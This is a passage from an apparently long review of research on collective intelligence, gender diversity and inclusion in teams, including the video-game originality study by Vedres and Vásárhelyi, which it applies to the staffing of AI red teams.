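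Researchers also disagree about whether a single factor can account for collective intelligence. Graf, Gimpel and Barlow (2019), in *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence*, pooled 745 teams from 13 studies and found evidence of separate factors for generating ideas, resolving conflict and carrying out tasks. Graf-Drasch and colleagues later found the single factor only in well-structured tasks, which have a clear route to one right answer. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, analysed data with the same totals as the 2021 meta-analysis, 22 studies and 1,356 groups. They now favour a hierarchy in which collective intelligence emerges from collective memory, attention and reasoning.

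Whether generating ideas is a separate ability matters more for red teaming than the argument over individual intelligence, because a search for new failures has no clear route and no single right answer. If it is separate, a group could have a high general score and still be poor at thinking of prompts that nobody has tried.

### Measuring how a group works together

Riedl and colleagues also found that the way members collaborated, which they call process, was the strongest predictor of *c*, followed by individual skill and then group composition. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021), measures of process were about twice as important as individual skill. An organiser might conclude that money is better spent on helping testers collaborate than on recruiting different ones.

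Whether that follows depends on what "process" means. The researchers computed measures of collaboration from group-session data, then used machine learning to rank the predictors. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (Engel, Woolley and colleagues, 2014), an earlier study from the same research programme, shows what such data can look like. Groups worked through a shared online system, and Engel and colleagues recorded how much members communicated and how evenly. For tasks in a shared document, they also recorded how much text each member contributed. They took these measurements during the tasks that determined the groups' scores.

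Process and performance are difficult to separate with measurements of this kind. If the task is to copy out as much text as possible in a few minutes, a group whose four members all type steadily will have an even record of contributions and a high score, because both largely reflect the same typing. Performance can also affect process. A red team that has just found a way past a model's safeguards will probably post many variations on the trick in its message channel, so its busy log would be a result of its success, while a stuck team might go quiet because it is stuck.

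Individual skill has no such advantage, because researchers can measure it with separate tests. Process may therefore rank above skill partly because it is measured closer to the outcome. The ranking also compares how well each factor predicts performance, so "twice as important" does not mean that improving collaboration would help twice as much as recruiting more skilled people. A stronger design would measure collaboration on some tasks and use it to predict performance on others. Better still, researchers could change the process, for example by randomly assigning some groups to a rule that everyone speaks before anyone speaks twice.

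### Two recent studies of students

Rowe, Hattie and Munro tested 85 students at an Australian university in 29 groups of two to five. The groups did five tasks, including vocabulary, matrix puzzles and brainstorming. A two-factor model fitted the scores better than a one-factor model, but it still fitted poorly by the usual standards. One factor covered reasoning, memory and brainstorming, and the other covered vocabulary. None of the study's measures of collective intelligence significantly predicted how well the groups did on a further exercise about surviving on the moon.

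Rowe and colleagues also found no significant correlation between a group's total score and the share of women (−0.17), unevenness in speaking turns (0.19) or social perceptiveness (0.27). Woolley and colleagues reported a correlation almost identical to the last one, 0.26, as significant because they studied more groups. Rowe and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a correlation of 0.52, which was the correlation between *c* and checkers. A study with 29 groups has only about a 28% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26.

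Their estimate for the share of women has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.50 to 0.21, which is consistent with a serious drawback, no effect or a modest benefit. The turn-taking result is somewhat more informative, because its interval of about −0.19 to 0.52 excludes a link as strong as the original −0.41, though not a weaker one. Groups with more even turn-taking reported feeling more cohesive but didn't score higher. This is a reason to distinguish two of the meanings of integration, talking during the task and feeling part of the team.

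Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, studied 105 randomly formed pairs of students in Sydney. The pairs did three tasks with right answers: applying decision rules, solving numerical problems with tempting wrong answers, and matrix reasoning. After the researchers controlled for intelligence, confidence, social sensitivity and several other traits, all-female pairs scored about half a standard deviation lower than all-male pairs. Mixed pairs did not differ significantly from all-male ones.

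The mediation analysis found two opposing links between the share of women and performance. Women again scored higher on social sensitivity, which Blanchard and colleagues measured with a different test, and the link through social sensitivity was 0.21. The remaining direct link was −0.54. The total was −0.33 (confidence interval −0.69 to 0.06), which was not statistically significant. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that the direct link reflects their choice of tasks, some of which tend to give men a small advantage. If so, even the sign of the link between women and group performance depends on the task, and puzzles with right answers are a poor guide to red teaming.

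This study compares all-male, mixed and all-female pairs, so it is better evidence about gender diversity than a correlation with the share of women. The estimated score of mixed pairs fell between those of all-male and all-female pairs, but it should have been the highest if gender diversity itself helped. Members of every pair talked to each other, so a lack of contact cannot explain why mixed pairs did not score highest.

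Equal turn-taking didn't predict performance either. When Blanchard and colleagues sorted the pairs into three types, the type that gained most from working together took turns less equally than the low-scoring type. The researchers suggest that the more knowledgeable partner may have taken the lead. The same could happen in a red team, where a Singaporean tester explaining why "ceca" is an insult would reasonably talk more than the others.

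### Groups that work by text or over a call

Many red-teamers would communicate through a message channel, without seeing each other's eyes. Engel and colleagues randomly assigned 68 groups of four to work either face to face or only by text chat. Members of the text groups sat in a large room among members of other groups and did not know who was in their own. In both conditions, a dominant first factor explained much of the variation, 49% face to face and 41% by text. Scores on the eyes test predicted *c* about equally well in each, so the test seems to measure something broader than reading faces.

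The share of women correlated 0.41 with *c* in the 36 text groups and 0.20 in the 32 others, a difference that could easily be chance. But the text result makes it less likely that the correlation arises because people behave better when they can see women in the room. Social sensitivity, as measured by the eyes test, accounts for about 0.17 of the 0.41, calculated from the correlations that Engel and colleagues published, which leaves 0.24 unexplained by the test.

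Barlow and Dennis, who found no general factor, also studied groups that communicated by text. Social sensitivity had inconsistent links with performance on their three tasks. Woolley's collaborators did find a factor in text-based groups, so text alone doesn't prevent one from appearing, but one positive result from them and one negative result from an independent team don't establish how common it is.

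Calls fall between text chat and meeting in person. In *Speaking out of turn*, Tomprou, Kim and colleagues, including Woolley (2021), put the members of 99 pairs in separate rooms and connected them by audio or video. Video made no significant difference to collective intelligence and was associated with less equal turn-taking. Neither the number of women in a pair nor the inequality in speaking turns correlated significantly with the collective-intelligence score. The table compares these results with those of other studies that report comparable correlations.

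| Study | Groups | Contact | Women | Uneven communication | Social sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woolley and colleagues | Up to 192 | Face to face | 0.23 | −0.41 | 0.26 |
| Engel and colleagues | 32 | Face to face | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.53 |
| Engel and colleagues | 36 | Text | 0.41 | −0.41 | 0.55 |
| Tomprou and colleagues | 99 pairs | Audio or video | 0.15 | −0.13 | 0.33 |
| Rowe and colleagues (2024) | 29 | Face to face | −0.17 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

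Social sensitivity has the most consistent results, with a positive correlation in every row. The correlations for women and for uneven communication change sign in the last row, which has the smallest sample and is the only one from an independent team. Results for the amount of communication are even less consistent. Groups that communicated more scored higher in both of Engel's conditions (0.47 by text and 0.52 face to face), but pairs that talked more scored lower in Tomprou's study (−0.24). An organiser therefore can't assume that more messages between testers mean better teamwork.

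Tomprou and colleagues also report some of the few figures in this research on demographic differences other than gender. A pair's score had almost no correlation with similarity in ethnicity (−0.02) and slightly negative correlations with gaps in age (−0.15) and education (−0.18). None of the three was statistically significant. With 99 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for ethnicity runs from about −0.22 to 0.18, so ethnic diversity could still modestly help or hurt performance. The tasks were also general, so pairs had little chance to benefit from the different knowledge that people of different backgrounds bring.

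## Did inclusion decide whether gender diversity made video games more original?

Vedres and Vásárhelyi tested whether the benefit of diversity depends on integration, which the collective-intelligence studies did not. They studied commercial video games rather than laboratory tasks, and they measured originality instead of a general score. They concluded that diversity helps only when the women on a team are well connected, but the effect is small, and it shrinks when the comparison is between games from the same firm.

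### From credit lists to networks

The data came from MobyGames, a website where volunteers catalogue games and their credits. Vedres and Vásárhelyi collected 8,617 games, which listed about 73 developers each on average. They kept 4,011 of these, made by 1,354 firms and released between 1993 and 2009. They measured the strength of a tie between two developers by the number of earlier games both had worked on.

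Two of their filters affect what the results mean. They dropped 643 games because the team's network contained no women, so the main analysis compares teams that have few women with teams that have more, and includes no all-male teams. They dropped 3,160 games by requiring each team to have more than one tie and fewer than 2,000. A team of 64 people who had all worked together on one earlier game would have 2,016 ties, so its new game would be excluded. The rule therefore removed some of the best-connected large teams, as well as teams with almost no shared past.

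To measure originality, Vedres and Vásárhelyi recorded which of 105 stylistic elements each game had, such as genre, visual perspective and features of gameplay and sound. A game's originality is its average cosine distance from all the games of the previous five years. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity, which here is the number of elements two games share divided by the square root of the product of their totals. If one game has four elements, another has nine and they share three, their similarity is 3/√(4 × 9) = 0.5, and their distance is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

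*Game Changer* (de Vaan, Stark and Vedres, 2015) had used this measure before and kept it separate from critical acclaim, so it doesn't reflect whether an unusual game is any good. It also differs from the standard for novelty in red teaming, where a team would get no credit for resubmitting a rare but known failure. If only one of 1,000 games released over five years was about conducting an orchestra, an exact copy would have a distance of zero from that game but a large distance from the other 999, so it would score almost as well as the original. Vedres and Vásárhelyi report similar results with another measure of novelty and with windows of one, three and seven years, so their finding doesn't depend on this formula alone.

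### One team, two networks

They measured gender diversity with Blau's index. For a team of six with two women, it is 1 − [(1/3)² + (2/3)²] = 4/9, or about 0.44. The article gives the maximum as 1, for a team with equal numbers of women and men, but the formula peaks at 0.5 with two categories, so they must have rescaled it. Doubling it would give this team 0.89. The rescaling doesn't affect the main results, because they measured diversity in standard deviations in the regressions.

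Blau's index does not reflect who has worked with whom. To capture this, Vedres and Vásárhelyi used three measures of inclusion and a combination of them.

- *Mixing* is the lack of segregation. It starts from a coefficient, r, that compares the share of ties within each gender with the share one would expect by chance. Complete segregation gives r = 1, chance gives 0, and an excess of ties between women and men gives a negative number. Mixing is 1 − r, divided by the largest value in the data.
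- *Bonding* is the strength of all ties between women and men, divided by the strength of all ties in the team.
- *Incorporating* is the share of the team's women who are at the centre of its network. The centre consists of the members with the shortest distance to their furthest teammate. (The published formula takes the logarithm of this share, which has no value if no woman is at the centre, so they must have made some adjustment for such teams.)
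- *Combined inclusion* is the product of the three.

In the team of six, A and B are the women and C, D, E and F are the men. In one possible network, the six form a chain in alphabetical order. A and B have made two games together, B and C one, C and D three, D and E two, and E and F two. In another, the women are in the middle. A has made three games with C, two with D and one with B, while B has made two with E and two with F. The strengths of the ties add up to ten in both networks, but ties between women and men account for one of the ten in the chain and nine in the other network.

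| Measure | Chain | Women in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Blau's index | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Bonding | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Women at the centre | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Mixing, before the final division | 0.48 | 1.67 |

The two teams have the same composition and the same amount of shared experience. If inclusion lets a team benefit from its diversity, the second team should tend to make the more original game.

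Bonding is a proportion, so it doesn't show how much women and men have worked together. A team of 60 people with only two ties would score the maximum of 1 if each tie joined a woman and a man, even though almost none of its members had worked together.

### Small effects in the main analysis

When the regression didn't include a measure of inclusion, teams that were one standard deviation more gender-diverse made games that were 0.09 standard deviations more original (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.12). That is the difference between a game in the middle of the originality ranking and one at about the 54th percentile. The regressions controlled for team size, team experience, newcomers, award-winning developers, platform and release year, among other things.

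Vedres and Vásárhelyi then added inclusion and its interaction with diversity. They measured each variable in standard deviations above its lowest value, so the coefficient on diversity estimates its effect in the least inclusive teams. This is b1 in the equation for the claim, and the interaction is b3. Vedres and Vásárhelyi's supplementary tables, posted with the preprint, give these estimates:

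| Inclusion measure | Diversity at lowest inclusion | Inclusion at lowest diversity | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonding | −0.010 | −0.134 | 0.057 |
| Incorporating | 0.033 | −0.073 | 0.038 |
| Combined | 0.040 | −0.115 | 0.048 |

The table for mixing repeats the figures for combined inclusion, apparently by mistake. In the bonding row, an increase of one standard deviation in gender diversity changes originality by −0.010 in teams with the least bonding, by 0.047 in teams one standard deviation above that level, and by about 0.10 in teams two standard deviations above it.

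The article's abstract gives 0.04 to 0.09 as the gain from one standard deviation of diversity at maximal inclusion. According to Vedres and Vásárhelyi's preprint, however, these figures are interaction coefficients, which measure how much the effect of diversity grows with each standard deviation of inclusion. They come from an analysis of firm averages, and the preprint's range for individual games is 0.04 to 0.06.

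Because none of the three coefficients in the first column differs significantly from zero, Vedres and Vásárhelyi conclude that diversity without inclusion brings no advantage, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish this. For combined inclusion, the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about 0.00 to 0.08. In the least inclusive teams, diversity could have no effect or one nearly as large as the 0.09 in the simple regression. The data are consistent with diversity helping only when the team is integrated, but also with diversity helping on its own and integration adding to the benefit. In medical research, *Gender-diverse teams produce more novel and higher-impact scientific ideas* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) found that mixed-gender teams had an advantage that persisted after controlling for team structure and network position.

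Predicted originality rises by 22% when a team moves from the lowest to the highest diversity in the data while combined inclusion stays at its maximum. The equivalent figures are 20% for bonding, 10% for mixing and 7% for incorporating. These predictions describe extreme teams. The average combined inclusion score was only about 0.06, roughly what a team gets by scoring 0.4 on each of the three parts.

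Inclusion also explains little of the variation in originality between games. Based on the sums of squares in the preprint, diversity explained about 0.7% of that variation, bonding and its interaction with diversity explained another 0.4%, and all the variables together explained about 11%.

### When one woman has all the ties

Among the least diverse teams, those with higher inclusion were less original. Each additional standard deviation of bonding was associated with a drop in originality of 0.13 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.21), and each additional standard deviation of mixing with a drop of 0.07. In the bonding model, the association becomes positive at about 2.4 standard deviations above the lowest diversity. Vedres and Vásárhelyi estimate that teams need about 23% women, well integrated into the network, before they gain in originality. In a team of ten, that means three women.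 The industry average was 19%.

They attribute the harm at low diversity to tokenism. A lone woman with close ties to her male colleagues may adopt their way of thinking, or feel unable to express a different view. This is plausible, but they had no record of what anyone said, and the measure allows another explanation. In a team of six with one woman, if everybody has worked with everybody else once, five of the 15 ties involve her, so bonding is 0.33. It can reach 0.9 only if the men have hardly worked with each other. Some teams with a "highly included" lone woman may therefore be groups of near-strangers who each know her, and such groups could make less original games for reasons unrelated to tokenism.

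Another comparison covered 306 firms that had made games only with men and then included women for the first time. The first game with a woman on the team was slightly less original than the last one without, but the difference was not significant. This fits the view that adding one unconnected woman brings no immediate gain. But this simple before-and-after comparison does not account for the gradual decline in originality across the industry after a peak in 1996, so a firm whose originality held steady might have been doing comparatively well.

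In red teaming, the warning about token members applies more to opinions than to knowledge. The only Singaporean on a team may stop objecting to jokes her colleagues find harmless if she gets on well with them, but she will still know what "ceca" means.

### Comparing a firm with itself

Studios differ in many ways that credit lists don't record. For instance, a studio with steady profits may be able to fund risky ideas and keep its staff for years, which builds ties between women and men. Its games would be original and its teams inclusive even if neither caused the other.

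One way to reduce this problem is to compare games made by the same firm, using firm fixed effects. Vedres and Vásárhelyi write that their results hold under this test, but the supplementary tables show considerably weaker ones. The interaction with bonding fell from 0.057 to 0.018, with incorporating from 0.038 to 0.020, and with combined inclusion from 0.048 to 0.032. None of the three was significant at the 5% level. The number of games also fell, from 4,011 to 3,368, but the standard errors barely grew, so the lack of significance is mainly due to the smaller estimates. When the analysis used firm averages instead, the interactions with bonding and combined inclusion were larger than in the main analysis, at 0.094 and 0.073.

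So most of the pattern comes from differences between firms. Firms with many well-connected women made more original games than other firms, but it is much less clear that a given firm made more original games when its teams became more diverse and inclusive. An organiser who wants to improve a red team needs evidence about what happens when the same organisation changes its teams.

The type of game may be part of the explanation. *Diversity and Innovation*, another study of game development teams, found that teams with more women disproportionately made non-violent games and games with playable female leads. A studio that specialises in such games may attract women who stay for several projects and so build ties with male colleagues, and its games would look unusual in an industry full of shooters. Inclusion would then be a by-product of the studio's speciality.

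### How much depends on the measures?

Bonding is mathematically linked to diversity. If ties form without regard to gender, bonding should on average equal the share of all possible pairs that are mixed. In a team of six, that share is 5 of 15 with one woman and 8 of 15 with two. For a team of n people, it is Blau's index multiplied by n/(n − 1). Bonding therefore tends to rise with the number of women even if nobody treats them differently, and the product of diversity and bonding behaves partly like diversity squared.

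A regression could show a positive interaction between diversity and bonding even if inclusion had no effect. If originality rose slowly with the first few women on a team and faster after that, the product of diversity and bonding could capture that curve. Adding a squared term for diversity would help separate the two explanations, but the published list of controls doesn't include one. Mixing should be less affected because it compares ties with what chance would produce, and its predicted rise was half as large as bonding's.

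Errors in identifying gender could also affect the results. Vedres and Vásárhelyi inferred gender from first names, using American records of baby names, and labelled 19% of the developers as women, 63% as men and 18% as unknown. When they checked 200 people per category by hand, the labels for women and men were almost always right. To test the effect of the unknowns, they relabelled a random 25% of them as men and repeated the analysis 100 times. The interactions with mixing and incorporating were no longer significant, but those with bonding and combined inclusion remained significant even when half the unknowns were relabelled as men.

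This was a fairly mild test, because about 77% of the people of unknown gender would be men if they had the same proportions as the people of known gender. Bonding, the only measure that passed, is also the one with a built-in link to diversity.

An earlier analysis of the same database, Vásárhelyi's doctoral dissertation *Computational and relational understanding of gender inequalities in science and technology* (2020), came to a different result for one form of integration. It studied 5,042 games with two other network measures. The first was the absence of gender segregation, and its interaction with diversity was positive and significant (0.065), as in the later article. The second was how close all team members were to each other in the network, regardless of gender. Closer teams made more original games (0.092), but the interaction between closeness and diversity was only 0.016 and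 not significant.

The two measures had a slight negative correlation (−0.19), so a team could have closely connected members and still be segregated by gender. If the dissertation's results are right, connecting everybody helps a team whatever its gender mix, but the extra benefit for diverse teams depends on ties between women and men. An organiser who opens a message channel for the whole team may therefore help the team without gaining the extra benefit of diversity.

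### Inclusion or experience?

A woman on her first game has no ties in the data, so she adds nothing to her team's measured bonding, even if she talks to her colleagues all day and they take her ideas seriously. Two people who worked on the same large production have a tie, even if they sat in different buildings and never met. Vedres and Vásárhelyi had no data on communication or on joint work outside their set of games.

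Inclusion is hard to separate from experience, because women can score highly on it only if they have made games before. The regressions control for the number of newcomers and the team's average experience, but not for the experience of its women. Two teams can have the same average when one has veteran women and beginner men and the other has the reverse. The women in the first team are likely to be better connected. If that team makes the more original game, the reason could be their ties, but it could also be that experienced women know how to turn an unusual idea into a working game.

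If ties matter, a red team's organiser should put new testers in contact with the others. If experience matters, the organiser would do better to recruit women who have tested many models, and they could work alone.

### Diversity first, inclusion later

Vedres and Vásárhelyi also examined how firms became diverse and inclusive. For 308 firms with at least four games each, they calculated transfer entropy, which measures how much one variable's history helps to predict a second variable beyond what the second variable's own history predicts. Changes in diversity tended to predict later changes in inclusion in some firms, while changes in inclusion tended to predict later changes in diversity in others.

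In firms that ended up with more diversity and more inclusion, diversity tended to come first. Vedres and Vásárhelyi call this "home grown" inclusion, in which a firm hires women without existing ties and then employs them on one project after another. The alternative, hiring women and men who already know each other from another firm, showed no measurable advantage. Vedres and Vásárhelyi therefore advise firms to recruit unconnected women and be patient.

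Part of this order follows from how they measured inclusion. A woman who arrives without ties can form them only by completing a project with a colleague, so inclusion that develops within the firm can only come after hiring. Many of the histories were also short, which makes transfer entropy difficult to estimate. The outcome in this analysis was a firm's later diversity and inclusion, so it did not test which order led to more original games.

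The advice suits a lab with a permanent red team, which can bring the same testers back for each new model. It is less useful to someone organising a single two-week campaign, because the benefits would come after the campaign was over. If past ties do allow a team to benefit from its diversity, that organiser would do better to recruit women and men who have already tested models together.

### Games that reviewers ignored

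More original games tended to get better reviews, but only 2,677 of the 4,011 games had a review score. The chance of having one fell sharply as the share of women on the team rose. In the statistical model of which games had reviews, the negative coefficient for diversity was seven times its standard error.

Among reviewed games, those by diverse and inclusive teams scored slightly lower than others of similar originality. This difference was no longer significant once Vedres and Vásárhelyi corrected for which games got reviewed. They found no significant link between a game's sales and the combination of diversity and inclusion.

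They suspect that male reviewers prefer games made by men, and point to the mostly male staff lists of three gaming websites. This is possible, since reviewers can see the developers' names. But the lists include many people who don't review games, and reviewers may have skipped these games because of their subject or intended audience. An experiment that showed reviewers the same game with different names in the credits could help distinguish between these explanations.

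The reviewers had no influence on the main result, because the originality score depends only on a game's features. Red teaming has no equivalent score. A novel failure counts only once someone confirms it, so if the people who check reports overlook those from certain testers, a count of confirmed failures will make diverse teams look worse than they are. Researchers comparing such teams could guard against this by removing testers' names from reports, although a report about an insult in Singlish may still reveal where its writer comes from.

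### One product or many reports

Vedres and Vásárhelyi expected diversity to fail without inclusion because women in game development are a minority who face discrimination, so colleagues may never consider their perspectives. The same reasoning could apply to ethnicity or nationality, but their data cover only gender. The reasoning applies less well to a team with members from many countries and no dominant group, because it isn't clear who would exclude whom.

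The type of work makes a bigger difference. A game is a single joint product, so a designer who wants it to have no combat needs the rest of the team to agree, and the idea will probably disappear if nobody listens to the designer. A red team can submit many separate findings, and one tester's report about a slur doesn't replace a colleague's report about leaked data. When team members are poorly connected, a game studio may therefore lose the whole value of an unusual idea, while a red team may lose much less.

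The difference is smaller when testers have to combine what they know, as with the shop chatbot's unconfirmed refunds, or when the majority decides which findings to submit.

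## Do other studies of teams find that diversity needs inclusion?

Vedres and Vásárhelyi suspected that game studios wasted women's ideas when the women had few ties to their colleagues. The psychologists Van Knippenberg, De Dreu and Homan (2004) proposed a general account of how teams waste what their members know in *Work group diversity and group performance*. In their categorization-elaboration model, diversity gives a team more information but can also stop the team from using it.

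### More information, less trust

The benefit depends on elaboration, in which members tell each other what they know, think it over individually, report their conclusions and discuss the implications. *Bridging Faultlines by Valuing Diversity* (Homan, van Knippenberg and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a surgical team. Surgeons, radiologists, anaesthetists and nurses each have to explain the part of an operation they understand, such as where the fracture is, and the others have to work out how it affects their own jobs. The testers of the shop chatbot would need to do much the same to discover that it could issue unconfirmed refunds.

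The harm begins with categorization. People sort their teammates into "us" and "them", and may then trust "them" less and cooperate and talk with them less. In the model, this bias causes the damage, not the sorting itself. A linguist can know that the rest of the team are engineers and still take their findings seriously.

Sorting is more likely when a team has a faultline, which is a split where several differences coincide. For example, a red team might have two women and two men, of whom two are linguists and two are engineers. If both women are linguists, gender and profession divide the team the same way, and each member shares a gender or profession with only one colleague. If one woman and one man are linguists, the differences cross, and each member shares a gender or profession with two colleagues. Blau's index is 0.5 for both gender and profession in either case, so it doesn't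 show whether the team has a faultline.

The model doesn't quite match the claim that diversity helps only when a team is integrated. If bias is strong enough, a badly integrated diverse team could do worse than a uniform one, rather than equally well. The model also describes groups that process information together, so it doesn't cover testers who work alone and send their reports to an organiser.

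*It's about the process, not the product* (Traylor, Dinh and colleagues, 2024) pooled 406 effects from 38,304 teams and found more social categorization, a process through which diversity can harm teams, in demographically diverse teams. *Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects* (Reinert, Buengeler and colleagues, 2025) systematically reviews research on the processes that could explain when diversity helps and when it harms.

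### Persuading a divided group that diversity helps

Homan and colleagues tested whether a group with a faultline can still use its information. They randomly assigned 184 students in Amsterdam to 46 groups of two women and two men. To make the gender split obvious, they gave a sham personality test and told every man that his type was "M" and every woman that hers was "F". They also seated the women on one side of a table and the men on the other during the task.

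Some groups read that research had shown that mixed-gender groups make better decisions, and the rest read that single-gender groups do. All groups then received twelve kinds of information about surviving in a desert. In some groups, every member got all twelve. In others, each member got four that everyone had and four that only members of their own gender had. The groups had 30 minutes to list useful things to take with them, and Homan and colleagues scored each list by the average expert ranking of its items.

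Groups that had read material in favour of diversity scored 6.95 out of 12 on average, and groups that had read material in favour of similarity scored 6.36. The published averages imply that the gap was a little over one point in groups with divided information and close to zero in groups whose members all had the same information. Video recordings showed that, among groups with divided information, those that had read in favour of diversity discussed the unshared facts more thoroughly. Groups that discussed these facts more thoroughly also tended to score higher, which is consistent with the theory.

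This is good evidence of an interaction, because the researchers randomly assigned what each group read. But the interaction was between beliefs and the spread of information. Every group had two women and two men, so the experiment can't show whether a mixed group does better than a uniform one under either belief. All groups also had the same twelve facts between them, whereas a diverse red team may know things that nobody on a uniform team knows. Homan and colleagues expect diversity to be worth more in real organisations for this reason.

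The scoring doesn't suit red teaming either. Adding a mediocre item to a good list lowered a group's average, whereas a red team loses nothing by adding a minor failure to its report.

The interaction explained about 9% of the variation in scores. With only 46 groups, it had to explain nearly that much to be statistically significant. If the true effect were smaller, a study of this size would usually miss it, and any significant estimate would be too large.

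### Feeling included

Being told that one's differences are useful is close to the third meaning of integration, feeling that colleagues value what one says. In *Inclusion and Diversity in Work Groups*, Shore, Randel and colleagues define inclusion as satisfying two needs, belonging and uniqueness. By this definition, a lone woman who gets on with her male colleagues by adopting their opinions belongs to the team but isn't fully included, though a count of past projects would still show her as well connected.

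For a 2013 study, Lisa Nishii surveyed employees in 100 units of a large American biomedical company about how inclusive their workplace was. Nielsen, Alegria and colleagues (2017) cite the study in *Gender diversity leads to better science* for the benefits of letting people express their identity freely and of valuing different views in decisions, including views that challenge the status quo. They conclude that such a climate can reduce bias and conflict and make people more satisfied with teamwork.

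Less conflict might encourage a tester to report an uncertain finding, but a team whose members get on well could still miss every new failure. Surveys also don't establish the direction of cause, since people in a unit that already runs smoothly may describe its climate more favourably.

The share of women or minorities on a team may affect how included they feel. Nielsen and colleagues put the "critical mass" for either group at between 15% and 30% of a team, a range that includes Vedres and Vásárhelyi's estimate of 23% women. In support, Nielsen and colleagues cite an analysis of hundreds of autobiographical essays by academics. Women in fields where they had reached a critical mass described less stereotyping and more involvement in decisions. The essays are evidence of what the academics experienced, but they don't show how original the academics' work was.

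Women may also help a team share and use its members' knowledge. Nielsen and colleagues describe a study of 60 interdisciplinary research teams in which Aparna Joshi found that women recognised their colleagues' expertise accurately more often than men did. A red team with this skill would be less likely to dismiss the one person who understands a strange output.

### Brainstorming in a shared chat

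*Revisiting the Effects of Gender Diversity in Small Groups on Divergent Thinking* (Peter, Michinov and colleagues, 2021) describes a much larger experiment in which everybody was connected. The participants were 2,261 business students, most aged 16 or 17, at 64 French vocational high schools. A computer randomly divided each class into groups of three or four, making 711 groups in all.

Each student sat at a separate computer and had ten minutes to suggest new uses for a box. Half of the schools got a cardboard box and the other half a metal one, which students in a pretest had considered more masculine. Every idea appeared in a shared chat window next to its writer's name. The instructions were to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome unusual ones, combine and improve them, and avoid criticism.

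Peter and colleagues counted each student's distinct ideas and how many of ten categories, such as furniture or clothing, those ideas covered. Four raters also scored every idea from 1 to 5 for originality, and each student's originality score was the total. The table compares students in each type of group with students in all-female groups, after adjusting for the type of box and for how creative students had rated themselves a month earlier.

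| Type of group | Groups | Number of ideas | Variety | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 53 | −20% | −9% | −15% |
| One woman, others men | 220 | −27% | −13% | −24% |
| Two women, two men | 46 | −17% | −6% | −13% |
| One man, others women | 288 | −15% | −6% | −13% |

Only groups with a lone woman did significantly worse than the 104 all-female groups on all three measures. All-male groups and groups with a lone man also produced significantly fewer ideas than all-female groups, although the result for all-male groups was borderline. The metal box didn't give all-male groups the advantage that Peter and colleagues had thought possible.

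The originality figures mostly reflect the number of ideas, because a student's score was a total and someone with more ideas tended to score higher even if each idea was ordinary. In groups with a lone woman, the number of ideas and total originality were lower than in all-female groups by similar proportions, so the average idea was about as original.

Mixing men and women seems to have reduced the number of ideas by more than would be expected if women just wrote more ideas than men. In that case, mixed groups would fall between all-male and all-female groups in proportion to their share of women. Groups with a lone woman would produce about 14% fewer ideas than all-female groups, evenly split groups 10% fewer and groups with a lone man 6% fewer. The actual shortfalls were 27%, 17% and 15%. This comparison is rough, because it relies on only 53 all-male groups and Peter and colleagues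 did not test it.

Peter and colleagues suggest that a lone woman or man makes everyone more aware of gender and so creates a faultline, whereas in a group of two women and two men, everyone has an ally. Homan and colleagues, however, treated two women and two men as a perfect faultline. If either kind of group can count as divided, the theory is difficult to disprove without measuring how members see each other, which Peter and colleagues didn't do. They also mention a small study of 20 online groups in which the more gender-diverse groups tended to produce fewer ideas, although the researchers hadn't told members each other's gender. Unless members revealed their gender in conversation, the result can't be explained by members sorting each other by gender.

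The groups weren't fully comparable either. The computer drew each group from a single class, so all-female groups came mostly from classes with many girls, and those classes may have differed in other ways.

The students could read and build on each other's ideas, and as classmates they probably knew each other. If either form of integration were enough to make gender diversity helpful, mixed groups should have produced more ideas than single-gender groups. They produced about as many as all-male groups, or fewer, and every type of mixed group produced fewer than all-female groups. The claim that diversity needs inclusion could still hold if a lone woman in a chat can be connected without feeling included, but then opening a message channel would not be enough to include her.

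Mixed groups also had little to gain from their diversity in this task, because teenage girls and boys in the same class know much the same things about boxes. Speakers of different languages know different insults, so they would have more to gain from discussing how to provoke a chatbot.

### Novel papers by women and men

Evidence from medical research is more favourable to mixed teams. *Gender-diverse teams produce more novel and higher-impact scientific ideas* analysed 6.6 million biomedical papers from 2000 to 2019, according to *Gender-Balanced Teams Do Better Work* (2022), an article in Kellogg Insight. The researchers inferred authors' genders from their names and counted a paper as more novel if it cited works that other papers rarely cite together.

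Mixed-gender teams of six or more were 9.1% more likely to produce a novel paper than single-gender teams of the same size, and 14.6% more likely to produce a highly cited one. These are relative differences, so if 10% of papers by single-gender teams were novel, 10.9% of papers by mixed-gender teams would be. The advantage was largest for evenly balanced teams, and the researchers found the same pattern in more than 20 million papers from other sciences.

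They also tested other explanations. Mixed teams tended to cover more areas of expertise, which accounted for part of their advantage in novelty, but not all of it. The advantage also remained after adding fixed effects for individual researchers, which adjust for stable differences between scientists, so it isn't just that more original scientists join mixed teams.

The researchers didn't test why mixed teams did better. Brian Uzzi, one of the researchers, thinks gender affects how scientists come up with and choose between ideas. Northwestern University's *Gender balanced teams produce more innovative impactful scientific research* (2022) mentions communication in which people listen to each other and build on each other's ideas. That would fit the categorization-elaboration model, but the papers contain no record of who listened to whom.

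Teams that publish a paper together may already be integrated. Co-authors have usually agreed to work together, continued until they had a result and approved the same text. If a woman leaves a project because nobody listens to her, her name may never appear on the paper. So the data probably include few teams whose women and men had no working relationship, which are the teams needed to test whether diversity helps without integration. Papers with many authors are an exception, since someone who supplied tissue samples may never have spoken to most of the others.

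A paper can also score high on novelty without much conversation between co-authors, because one of them can add an unfamiliar reference alone. Nielsen and colleagues describe a study in which medical papers with more women among their authors were more likely to analyse differences by sex or gender. Women could bring that interest even to an all-female team, so composition alone could produce the effect.

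### Hundreds of studies and a tiny average

Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, combined 2,638 correlations from 615 reports in several languages.

| Kind of diversity | Examples | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval | Range of 80% of true correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
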